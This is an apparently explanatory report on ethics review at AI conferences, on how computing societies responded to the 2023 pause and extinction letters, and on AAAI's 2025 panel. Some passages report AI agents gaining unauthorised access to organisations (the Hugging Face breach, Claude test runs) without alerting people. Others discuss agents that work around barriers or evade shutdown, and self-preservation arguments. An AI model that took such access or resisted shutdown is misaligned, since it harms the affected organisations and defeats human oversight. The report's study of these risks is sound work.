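In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including those it was likely to reject anyway, because the organisers wanted authors to learn from the feedback. They rejected one paper from the main track because they decided its authors could not make the necessary changes in time. They accepted eight others conditionally, and all of them eventually appeared. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper, partly on ethical grounds.

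Rejections fell from four in 2020 to one in 2021, but the number of serious cases hardly changed, with 11 rejections and conditional acceptances in 2020 and nine in the main track in 2021. The drop may mean that more of the problems were ones authors could fix, rather than that the policy had softened.

The figures below for 2021 come from Bengio and colleagues and cover the main track only. The counts of flagged papers for 2022 and 2023 are from NeurIPS (2023), and those for 2024 are from NeurIPS (2024).

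| Year | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 | Partial figures, for datasets only |
| 2023 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | None |

The number of papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS gave the figures for 2022 as 362 and 112, without explaining the difference. There seems to be no published count for 2025 or 2026.

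Changes in the rate are not reliable evidence of how seriously researchers take ethics, because the rate also depends on the wording of the form and on how readily reviewers use it. The organisers of the 2023 review thought the lower rate that year, especially for datasets, showed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but by the same reasoning they would have become careless in 2024, when the rate jumped.

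The outcomes of ethics reviews would be more informative than flags, but NeurIPS has published few since 2021, so nobody outside the organising committee can tell whether the extra reviewers have prevented anything.

### Reasons for flags

In 2021 the most common reasons for flagging papers were the potential uses and impact of the work (52 papers), privacy and security (51), and research integrity, such as plagiarism (47), followed by discrimination and bias (34). By 2023 discrimination and bias was the most common reason in the main track, with 122 papers, up from 47 in 2022. Some of the increase comes from a change to the form, which in 2023 required reviewers to choose at least one subject. In 2022 they had marked none for 80 of the flagged papers.

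The list had no subject specific to catastrophic risk. A paper that could help someone make a biological weapon might go under potential uses or under security, along with papers on fake videos and leaked medical records. The totals therefore can't show how often reviewers worried about a catastrophe.

### Do reviewers agree?

Reviewers rarely agree about which papers to flag. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), so the agreement wasn't just chance. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did too only about 13% of the time.

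The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. For 61% of the papers that two of them read, at least one found no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other did find one, so the two disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Technical reviewers are inconsistent too. An earlier NeurIPS experiment implied that a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

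Many flags were mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers because the results were badly presented. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without a category, and the form had no space for an explanation. Luccioni and colleagues had to check all 115 by hand and found no apparent issue in 103.

Missed papers are a worse problem, and nobody knows how many there are. In both 2021 and 2022 the organisers searched submissions for words connected with surveillance, face recognition and biometric data, and found papers that reviewers should have flagged. In 2021 they also searched for datasets that their creators had withdrawn. Keyword searches take little effort and are worth doing, but they only find dangers that someone has already thought of.

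### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021, including every accepted paper that had gone through ethics review. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, were not public. Ethics reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in 67% of the reviews and removing something in 6%. They recommended identifying or discussing an ethical issue in about half of the reviews, and steps to reduce the harm in 27%.

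Authors who replied were always willing to accept at least some of the suggestions. That is encouraging, but adding a paragraph on misuse takes little effort. NeurIPS checked the changes before final acceptance only for papers it had accepted conditionally.

Authors often argued that their paper added no new risks to those of its research area, and some ethics reviewers accepted this. In 14 of the 96 reviews, the reviewer treated the problem as part of a larger one in the field. One reviewer acknowledged that people might misuse an image-generating method, but thought the concern was not unique to that method and should not prevent acceptance. Another thought it unfair to hold one group of authors responsible for using well-established datasets of doubtful origin.

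Other reviewers were stricter. One objected when authors defended their method's heavy use of data by saying, in effect, that every other method had the same fault. But the authors had a point, since rejecting their paper would not have changed the other methods. Precedent also spreads bad practice. When asked why they had used a withdrawn image dataset, one group answered that a paper at another leading conference had used it.

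### Rules on weapons, security and dual use

NeurIPS adopted its code of ethics in April 2023, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). NeurIPS refuses research that aims to make weapons more lethal. It also expects researchers to consider whether their work could open security holes or cause serious accidents and, if so, to take "concrete steps" to recommend or implement protection. Researchers who find a weakness in someone else's system should follow the owner's procedure for reporting it.

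On dual use, the code says that people should release models with a high risk of misuse only with "necessary safeguards", such as making users agree to a code of conduct. Such an agreement would hardly stop a terrorist, though it might deter a careless student. The code also calls for enough information to let others reproduce the results, which can include the source code and the trained model. This openness is good for nearly all research, but full instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability could defeat the safeguards, and the code doesn't specify which rule takes priority.

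ICLR described its ethics review procedure in 2023. The program chairs reviewed 190 flagged papers and decided which to send to an ethics committee. The chairs handled papers on models with potential ethical biases, such as large language models, themselves if nobody had deployed the model and there was "no immediate harm". The committee examined at least 20 papers in detail, and five were accepted only after their authors addressed its concerns. ICLR reported no rejections on ethical grounds.

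The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing, adopted ACM's code of ethics in March 2020, so the code's general duties apply to ACL authors. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field, and adds that norms evolve. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) gives reviewers and editors separate advice on what to flag.

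Ethics chairs at ACL sort flagged papers before asking anyone for a full review. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), they counted 391 flagged papers, 75 of which needed a full ethics review. They found major issues in 27 and recommended rejecting four more. Sorting saves the ethics reviewers a lot of unnecessary reading, but it doesn't catch problems in papers that nobody flags.

ICML's reviewers can also raise ethical concerns, but its best-known enforcement campaign of 2026 targeted reviewers who broke the rules by using AI to write their reviews. The organisers hid instructions in papers to catch them, then rejected the offenders' own papers. The campaign caught about 2% of authors, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. No comparable method exists for detecting research that might contribute to a catastrophe. ICLR's 2023 procedure, like the NeurIPS and ACM codes,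 does not mention loss of control.

### A dataset gathered without consent

Suppose some researchers copy a million messages from an online forum for people with a serious illness. They train a model to guess each person's diagnosis and plan to publish the messages with their paper. They haven't asked the forum or its users.

Reviewers can tick a box for concerns about "data privacy, copyright, and consent". Under the NeurIPS code, anyone who builds a dataset about real people should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. If the data came from a forum, an ethics reviewer can read the forum's terms of service and check whether the dataset still contains names or other identifying details. The program chairs can then make removing the dataset a condition of acceptance, or reject the paper if its results are worthless without the data.

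In 2021, the ethics chairs of NAACL, a North American conference on language processing, distinguished between reusing a dataset that someone had already scraped from the web and scraping a new one to distribute. They also warned that an ethics section could not make up for violating people's privacy to collect data.

In these cases, everyone can see who may have suffered and who is responsible, and the remedy is fairly clear. Experts can still disagree, though, privacy law differs between countries, and many researchers have no ethics board at their institution to consult. In 2022, NeurIPS's ethics chairs confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 dataset papers that reviewers had flagged. They judged 25 serious, and another four bad enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

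### A paper on more autonomous agents

Suppose a different team invents a general method for training AI agents to work longer without help. When an agent gets stuck, it looks for another way to finish the job instead of stopping to ask. The team tests the method on programming tasks inside a sealed computer system. The work involves no personal data or human subjects, so most checklist questions on research ethics don't apply. Under societal impact, the team writes that criminals could use agents to commit fraud and that people should supervise the agents.

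The closest box on the reviewer's form is "safety and security". A thoughtful reviewer might tick it, because an agent that works around obstacles could also work around a security barrier or a person trying to stop it. But reviewers mostly judge whether a method is new and works. The paper mentions misuse, nobody has been hurt, and many similar papers have already appeared, so a reviewer could easily choose "no or very minor ethics concerns", which would end the ethics review.

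If the reviewer did flag the paper, it might not reach anyone who studies the control of AI. In 2021, 92 of NeurIPS's 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination, bias or fairness, and 34 in privacy and security. The listed areas did not include control of autonomous systems. The ethics reviewers would probably ask for a longer discussion of misuse and some limits on who can download the trained agent. The authors could agree to both and still publish the method, the part other developers would copy.

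The program chairs would have no good reason to reject the paper, since it breaks no rule. Under ICLR's 2023 procedure, it might not have gone to the ethics committee, because the team has not deployed the agent. At an ACL conference, a modest improvement on a popular kind of system would fall within the norms of the field.

Accepting this one paper is defensible. The method may be useful, the agent is probably too weak to escape anyone's control, and another team might publish something similar a month later.

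### Harm that builds up over many papers

That decision becomes a problem when it is repeated. If each new paper lets an agent work 20% longer without supervision, then after 20 papers an agent that used to manage one hour can manage about 38 (1.2 to the 20th power), or roughly a working week. As in the 2021 impact statements, each team can truthfully say that its work adds little risk, and an ethics reviewer who compares the paper with the previous one will agree.

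ACL Rolling Review's definition of a substantial issue has the same weakness. If a substantial issue is one that falls outside current norms, each accepted paper shifts those norms a little, and the next paper only has to stay close to the new ones. A field's norms could change a lot this way without anyone deciding that they should.

Ethics review would catch more if conferences set fixed limits. For example, a conference could decide that once agents can work unsupervised for a full day, any paper that extends this must report whether its agents still stop when told to. Teams that published before agents reached that limit would have nothing extra to do. The organisers would need to agree on how to measure autonomy, and companies that disliked the rule could publish elsewhere. But the rule would give reviewers something to check, which a general duty to "consider" harm does not.

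Another option is to review a whole research area every year or so. Liu and colleagues suggested that authors say which harms are specific to their paper and which belong to the field, and draw on earlier impact statements when planning new work. That would help anyone reviewing the whole area. But ethics reviewers are assigned individual papers, and under the procedures described here, nobody is responsible for assessing the combined risks of many papers.

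Ethics review may put more pressure on people who reveal a danger than on people who create it. Liu and colleagues mention an ethics reviewer who wanted authors to remove an example of an attack, and another who would have preferred a privacy attack to come with a defence. Both requests are reasonable. But a paper showing how an agent can evade a shutdown command looks more alarming than one that makes agents more persistent, though the second may create the danger that the first reveals. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers flag safety research more often, which would be worth knowing before making the penalties heavier.

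### The case against stronger review

The first complaints were about censorship. After the four rejections in 2020, a critic on Twitter asked how NeurIPS would guard against "ideological biases", and since when conferences policed the ethics of technical papers. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like him lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in qualitative work. New Vision Tech News' *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020) reported both comments.

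Chowdhury may have been fair about the critic's skills, but didn't answer the question about bias. Computational Complexity warned more carefully of "a fine line" between rejecting a paper because its authors had broken professional rules, which could be legitimate, and rejecting it because someone disliked its questions or results. One reader asked whether the criteria were transparent and said it would be ironic if they were not.

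NeurIPS has published its code of ethics, which gives authors a better idea of what to expect. It also lets authors decide whether to make the ethics reviews of their accepted papers public. But this doesn't help outsiders judge the rejections, which matter most to critics. A short public explanation of each rejection, without the authors' names, would help and take little work. "Censorship" is also a strong word for a rejection, since authors can still put the paper online.

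Evidence that ethics reviewers disagree supports the complaint that their decisions are arbitrary. If a conference had rejected every paper that a single ethics reviewer objected to in 2021, many papers would have been rejected because of who happened to review them. Precise rules would reduce this problem, which is one reason to prefer a required test to a general power to reject papers. Conditional acceptance also makes mistakes less serious, since authors can usually add an experiment or remove a dataset.

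Stronger review would also take more people. If reviewers had flagged 10% of the 21,575 papers submitted to the NeurIPS main track in 2025, giving each flagged paper two ethics reviews would have taken about 860 ethics reviewers, with five papers each. NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers in 2024. Checking only papers that make general-purpose agents more capable would take far fewer reviewers, but they would have to understand both the technology and how it could go wrong.

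Harsher penalties could also make authors less honest. An author who describes a serious danger gives reviewers a reason to flag the paper, so if flags often led to rejection, authors would be safest saying little. The NAACL chairs thought a punitive process would be "counter-productive" and preferred to help researchers improve. They also protected their ethics reviewers by not letting any of them judge papers from their own country. Reviewers who could block a valuable paper would need even more protection.

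Education works best for people who didn't know they were causing a problem. It is less useful when authors understand the danger and have good reasons to publish anyway, such as a job offer or a rival about to publish first. A conference could keep its advisory process for most papers and set a few firm requirements for the most dangerous research, much as NeurIPS already does for weapons.

Ethics review may do more good earlier in the research. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own reviews to help decide which projects to approve, and had cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. Like the review boards that IEEE's AGI committee proposed in 2016, these reviews start early but have the weakness of answering to the organisation they oversee. They could also follow a series of projects instead of judging one paper.

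## How did societies respond to calls for a pause and warnings of extinction?

In 2023, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (FLI) called on laboratories to pause training of the largest models for six months, and another group, the Center for AI Safety, called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. None of the large computing societies seems to have endorsed either request. Nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of AAAI wrote a letter that addressed neither subject. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, opposed the pause and denied that AI was an existential threat.

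### What the two groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. FLI asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody had a reliable way to test for that, so it was a very high standard to reach in six months.

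In its letter, FLI raised both near-term ethics concerns and catastrophic risk. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and then, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It cited research from both sides, including a well-known FAccT paper on the dangers of large language models. But the two sides remained divided, and BCS's *Helping AI grow up without pressing pause* pointed out that some of the researchers FLI had cited disagreed with the letter.

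Anyone could sign the pause letter online, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Bengio, Russell and Selman first among the prominent signatories and identifies Selman as a past president of AAAI. Few of the signatories ran a laboratory that could train the kind of model the letter covered. In 1974, by contrast, biologists had stopped their own experiments. Blue and Hogan also note that the biologists stopped work first and then met to write rules, whereas FLI published its principles in 2017 and asked for a pause in 2023. By then, companies were already selling the technology.

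On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but leaders from Meta did not. Three winners of the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour, also signed, but the award does not entitle them to speak for ACM.

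The second appeal was easier to sign because signers didn't have to support stopping any work. AIwire (2023) reported that some critics of the pause letter thought FLI had overstated the risk, while others accepted the risk but disliked the proposed pause. Only those who thought the risk was overstated had a reason to refuse the one-sentence appeal.

### The letter from AAAI's presidents

In April 2023, AAAI's website carried a letter from its president, Francesca Rossi, its president-elect, Stephen Smith, and 17 past presidents going back to 1980. At least five of the 19 signatories had served on the 2008–09 panel, including both its chairs. The signatories offered "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field".

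They began their letter with the benefits of AI, such as cancer screening, weather prediction and finding the structures of proteins. They also listed concerns about errors, bias, privacy, jobs and "bad actors with new tools". They did not mention extinction, loss of control or any pause in training large models like the one FLI's letter had proposed, but they encouraged AAAI's members to expand work on safety and to study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

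Their requests were modest. They asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications", encourage good risk assessment and give scientists enough resources to study large models. They asked companies to let university researchers use their models and to share information about their work on safety and fairness. Fourteen of the 19 gave a university as their affiliation, so they were partly asking for help for their own laboratories. But the requests were reasonable, because outsiders can't check a company's safety claims if they can't examine its models.

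Selman could consistently sign both this letter and FLI's because the presidents had neither supported nor opposed a pause. Their neutrality probably also helps explain how they got 19 signatures. If they had taken a side, someone would have refused to sign, much as FLI's 90% rule had discouraged precise wording at Asilomar.

### BCS against the pause

BCS opposed the pause much more directly. Its Fellows Technical Advisory Group, a committee of more than 20 senior members, drafted the paper against it. In the paper, BCS argued that a pause would not work, would delay useful research and would be "asymmetric", because criminals and uncooperative governments would carry on. Penketh's *AI time to press the pause button* quotes Adam Leon Smith, who chaired the group, giving the main reason at a panel discussion: "we didn't believe anyone would stop".

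He was right about that, since no leading laboratory announced a pause in response. FLI had anticipated part of the objection by asking for verification and, if necessary, government action. But it did not explain how an inspector would confirm that a foreign laboratory had stopped training, so BCS had a good point about asymmetry.

The argument about lost benefits was weaker. BCS objected to "pausing all AI research and development" and warned of delays to work on climate change, hunger and disease. But FLI had said explicitly that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general", so a team training a small model to read medical scans could have continued. BCS could have argued that larger general models would soon help with medicine too, but it instead called ChatGPT a distraction from the effort to make AI reason better.

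BCS also relied on a forecast. It thought large language models were not a significant improvement in reasoning, and that it was "somewhat misleading" to expect overly powerful AI within six months "or even six years". The six-month forecast was correct. The six years run until 2029, but by July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were warning that AI progress could soon exceed people's ability to control it.

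In place of a pause, BCS recommended independent audits, clear health warnings, registered professionals and "sandboxes", in which regulators supervise trials of a product. These are sensible measures, but BCS acknowledged that some did not exist yet. There were no accredited AI certification schemes or auditors, and the technical standards they would need were at least 12 to 18 months away. Preparing this alternative would therefore have taken two or three times as long as FLI's proposed pause, while laboratories remained free to train larger models.

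### "A force for good"

BCS began collecting signatures for an open letter on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement on extinction. The letter opens, "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". It predicts that AI will do a great deal of good if people make the right choices about how to build and use it. It also calls for professional standards, a code of conduct and "fully resourced regulation". According to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, BCS organised the letter to counter "AI doom".

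The two halves of that opening sentence don't fit together well. If a good outcome depends on making the right decisions, people need to know how bad the result of wrong ones could be. BCS ruled out the worst result without giving a reason or a probability. AAAI's panel also reassured the public without showing its reasoning in 2009, but its phrase "overall skepticism" at least left room for doubt.

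Rashik Parmar, BCS's chief executive, said in BCS's *Open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good* that AI "won't grow up like The Terminator". Russell and the other researchers who took extinction seriously were worried about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal and have a reason to avoid being switched off, not about evil robots. When an audience member at the panel discussion asked about a human override, Parmar answered that a person is always involved and "is the one who switches off the computer". His answer assumes that people will be able to switch the system off, which is what those researchers questioned.

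Smith had a better argument for focusing instead on the harm AI "can cause right now". He reminded the audience that an algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had led to more than a thousand children being moved into foster care, and that the scandal had brought down a government. Another panellist, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, partly defended FLI's letter, though not the pause. He worried that people would come to trust AI too quickly and supervise it less, which could make both kinds of harm more likely.

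In November 2023, BCS welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Business Biscuit's *Swindon-based BCS responds to signing of historic Bletchley Declaration on AI*. In the declaration, governments at the first AI safety summit agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". BCS could support this without contradicting itself, since a catastrophe need not threaten humanity's existence. However, the governments' tone was much less optimistic than "force for good".

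### Who was speaking for whom?

These documents have different standing, though newspapers can easily report any of them as the view of a profession. AAAI's 19 presidents wrote as "researchers who have served in leadership positions" and added that their opinions did not necessarily reflect those of their institutions. AAAI itself took no position by publishing their letter.

BCS's paper is closer to an official position. A small group wrote it, but it repeatedly uses the phrase "BCS believes". The open letter is good evidence of what BCS's leaders wanted to tell the government. BCS's *The future of AI* lists its chief executive and the chair of its council among the signatories, and BCS has described the letter's main claim as its own belief. But the letter is very poor evidence of what British computing professionals thought, because only 1,374 people had signed it by 14 July. Even if all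 of them had been BCS members, they would have been 2% of its roughly 70,000 members.

BvD, an association of German data protection officers, came closest to supporting the pause. Its *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023) announced that BvD's chair, Thomas Spaeing, had signed FLI's letter, and repeated the letter's complaint that nobody was doing the necessary planning. It did not say that the association itself had signed. BvD's members specialise in privacy law, so its support is little evidence of opinion among people who build AI.

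ACM's US policy committee did not join either side, although it warned of "catastrophic harm" in the generative AI principles it issued that June. A committee statement has more authority than a letter from individuals, but less than a vote of the members.

### Should a society take sides?

Legislators have to decide whom to believe about AI. One argument for professional societies taking a position is that their officers usually know more about computers than legislators do and have less money at stake than companies. Another is that companies and campaigners will take part in the debate even if societies stay out.

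But knowledge of computing isn't enough to judge whether a pause would work. That also depends on whether inspectors can detect a secret training run and on how governments behave, which a computer scientist may know little about. Technical experts also sometimes forecast badly. BCS's group misjudged how fast language models would improve, and Selman admitted that AAAI's panel had not foreseen the success of deep learning. A society can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, so that outsiders can see which are technical and which are guesses about politics.

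Members also disagree. If 60% of a society's members favour a slowdown and 40% oppose it, a statement in the society's name would misrepresent the minority, who may have joined to attend conferences and never agreed to support a campaign. Saying nothing would hide that most members were worried. The society could instead publish the vote and a dissenting opinion, as courts do. AAAI took a step in this direction with its 2025 survey, which included a question about halting AGI research.

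Industry ties give the public a reason to distrust what a society says. Three of the 19 presidents worked for companies, including Horvitz at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. A technology executive and a law firm partner edited the paper against the pause. These ties don't predict people's opinions very well, though, since executives at Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the warning about extinction. Pouget was "a bit cynical" about companies that ask for regulation, recalling that Facebook had called for it in general and then objected to each proposal. A society should therefore disclose its officers' interests whichever side it takes.

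A society can have its own interests too. BCS registers computing professionals, and Parmar's answer to "AI doom" was that "licensed and ethical professionals" should build AI. In a 2025 BCS/YouGov survey, 82% of respondents wanted chartered status for high-impact AI roles and 75% said they would trust a registered professional. The public may well be right to want this, since registration would make it easier to hold careless engineers to account. But even competent, honest engineers wouldn't learn from it how to control a system that nobody understands.

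The survey also shows why a society's reputation is worth protecting. If BCS is wrong about extinction, people may trust it less on audits or data protection, where it knows far more. It therefore has reason to be cautious about both warnings and reassurance, since either could prove false and damage its reputation. Officers who see maintaining public confidence as their job may find reassurance more tempting.

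Blue and Hogan, who criticised the Asilomar principles as self-regulation, would object to the question itself, because they favour giving people outside science and industry a say in which technologies to develop. A society could help by explaining the disagreement clearly and leaving the choice to voters, but it would still have to judge which risks were plausible enough to explain.

### Calls to slow down in 2025 and 2026

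FLI's October 2025 statement went further than its pause letter by calling for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. FLI later counted 134,015 signatures on the statement, more than four times as many as on the pause letter. BCS's stated policy in 2023 was to regulate "the use of AI, not the technology itself", which would rule out such a ban. ACM's European policy committee did not call for a ban in its brief on AI agents, which was also published in October 2025.

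The companies' position then began to change. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

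That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Neither AAAI nor BCS seems to have published a response, but the Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body outside computing, did discuss the breach. Its post *New report on AI hack raise serious governance questions* observed that the agents had never referred the problem to a person. Parmar's person at the switch can do little without being told there is a reason to press it. The post added that Anthropic had since reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation.

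Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the most detailed plan. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have offices and "employee-like access" at the leading laboratories, and governments to coordinate a slowdown, eventually with China. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give evaluators this access. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

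AAAI, ACM, IEEE and BCS do not seem to have replied publicly by early December. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) collected the views of individual researchers for New Zealand's Science Media Centre within three days, but they spoke only for themselves.

The events of September weakened BCS's main objection to a pause. In 2023 it was reasonable to say that nobody would stop, but it is harder to call a slowdown unrealistic now that the laboratories that would have to slow down say they want one. Asymmetry remains a problem, because a promise by four companies doesn't bind a fifth, and Amodei himself acknowledged that China's cooperation would be difficult to get. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also stressed that acting on the agreement would be harder than reaching it.

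Even if its members never agree on whether to slow down, a society could help answer technical questions that someone has to settle: how to measure a training run, what an inspector should look for, and how to protect a company's secrets during an inspection. IEEE's committees regularly answer questions of this kind, but at the pace of IEEE 7009, a standard they began now would be ready in 2033.

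## What did AAAI's 2025 panel and member survey conclude?

In March 2025, sixteen years after its first panel met at Asilomar, AAAI published a report by another presidential panel. Two of its members explained why people might lose control of advanced AI and did not try to reassure readers. The panel also surveyed AAAI's community. Most respondents doubted that "scaling up current approaches", which usually means training bigger models with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. Most also opposed halting AGI research until people could control the results. Journalists treated the doubts about scaling as a verdict on the future of AI, but those doubts are weak evidence of how dangerous AI might be.

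### Who wrote the report and who answered the survey

Francesca Rossi, AAAI's outgoing president, chose 24 experienced researchers for the panel and chaired it. According to AAAI (2025), the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, with one full-day meeting in January. Seven of its 25 members had also sat on the 2008–09 panel: Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. Fifteen other people helped with particular chapters. Bengio and Norvig were among those who helped with the one on AGI.

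*Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) lists the AAAI report's 17 chapters, which range from reasoning and hardware to sustainability and geopolitics. Each chapter gives some history, describes current research and open questions, and summarizes survey answers. AAAI described the findings as the panel members' opinions, not those of the institutions they work for.

The survey drew 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. Participation was voluntary, so the results may not represent AAAI's members, let alone AI researchers in general.

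Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world, compared with 55% for reasoning. A percentage may therefore describe about 150 people in one chapter and about 260 in another. A similar exercise that spring, CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), relied partly on roundtables with researchers, which are harder to count than survey answers but let people explain what they mean.

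### The argument about misaligned goals

Russell wrote the chapter on ethics and safety with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. They quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". They traced the danger to badly specified goals, as IEEE's AGI committee had in 2016. They called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. They thought a very capable AI system would probably pursue such a goal against people's interests, and people would be unable to stop it.

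The panel's report also repeated Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to preserve themselves and gather resources, but it called these behaviors "logical necessities" for almost any objective, which is too strong. A program that plans car journeys has an objective, but it does not protect itself from being switched off, because it has no information about shutdown. The argument applies only to systems that plan ahead in the real world and can foresee that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goals. Companies were trying to build agents with much of this ability in 2025, so the narrower argument is still worrying.

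Conitzer and Russell wrote that developers could now guide a model with ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to prefer the response that sounds most like Martin Luther King or Gandhi. They said most researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier. A model that understands such an instruction probably also understands that Midas wanted to eat. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, and Conitzer and Russell considered current alignment methods "extremely brittle". They also asked, without answering, what early signs might show that AI systems were escaping human control.

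They also covered misuse. Researchers had already shown that flipping one sign in a system designed to avoid highly toxic molecules made it generate them.

This was a big change from AAAI's 2009 interim report, which had called large-scale loss of control unlikely with little explanation. However, Russell had been making the argument for years, so his chapter is weak evidence that the seven people who served on both panels had changed their minds. All the members discussed and commented on the report, but AAAI's account of the process does not mention a vote on each chapter's claims.

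The chapter on embodied AI, which Mackworth chaired, is another sign of change. It found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building robots and similar agents that perform at a human level "or beyond". In 2016 the AI100 panel, under Stone, had called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible. Mackworth's chapter gave no date and acknowledged that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks.

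### Why researchers avoided speculating about the future

Conitzer and Russell blamed the field's past disappointments for its silence about long-term dangers. AI went through several "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists became sceptical of AI. Before deep learning succeeded, even many machine learning researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and emphasised that their work was rigorous statistics. AI researchers learned not to speculate, and philosophers such as Bostrom speculated instead.

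Two participants wrote this history, and they cite an article by Conitzer for the philosophers' role. But their account fits other evidence, such as the embarrassment about safety research that people described at Asilomar in 2017.

The norm against speculation was also one-sided. Predicting human-level machines within 20 years would seem speculative and dismissing the idea would seem sober, though both are forecasts. AAAI's first panel criticised futurists for dwelling on extreme outcomes and then made a forecast of its own. The norm also made more sense for promises than for warnings. Someone who promises a thinking machine and fails to deliver it has wasted a funder's money, but a warning can be useful even if the disaster is unlikely.

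Some researchers who studied present harms disliked speculation for a different reason. They suspected companies of emphasising extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract people from damage they were already doing. Conitzer and Russell wondered whether a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt thought it could, Barfield (2025) reported for AFP in *Startups and academics clash*. He said a company could claim that its technology was too dangerous for anyone else to operate, which would make everyone else dependent on the company. That motive is believable, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and Turing raised a similar concern without having a product to sell.

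By 2025 the norm was weaker. Conitzer and Russell noted that many leading academics had signed FLI's pause letter and that some ideas about the future were no longer futuristic. But the survey summary at the end of their chapter still referred to "long-term speculative research".

### Why the chapter rejected a split between ethics and safety

Conitzer and Russell thought it was misleading to say that ethics researchers study present harms and safety researchers study future ones. A self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is a safety problem today. Building AI that has a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong, so the risk of extinction is an ethical issue too. Some problems belong to both fields, such as a recommendation system that gradually draws people into conspiracy theories. The two communities had also long worked together against autonomous weapons.

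These examples show that the words overlap but, like earlier attempts to reconcile the two fields, they don't settle how a funder should divide a research budget. One of the chapter's questions for future research is more useful. Conitzer and Russell asked whether it is best to check a system when it is ready for release, build safety in from the start, or monitor the system in use, and both fields need an answer.

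They also asked whether AI research should go through the kind of ethics review that medical research does, and whether conferences should train reviewers to judge impact statements consistently.

### What respondents said about ethics and safety

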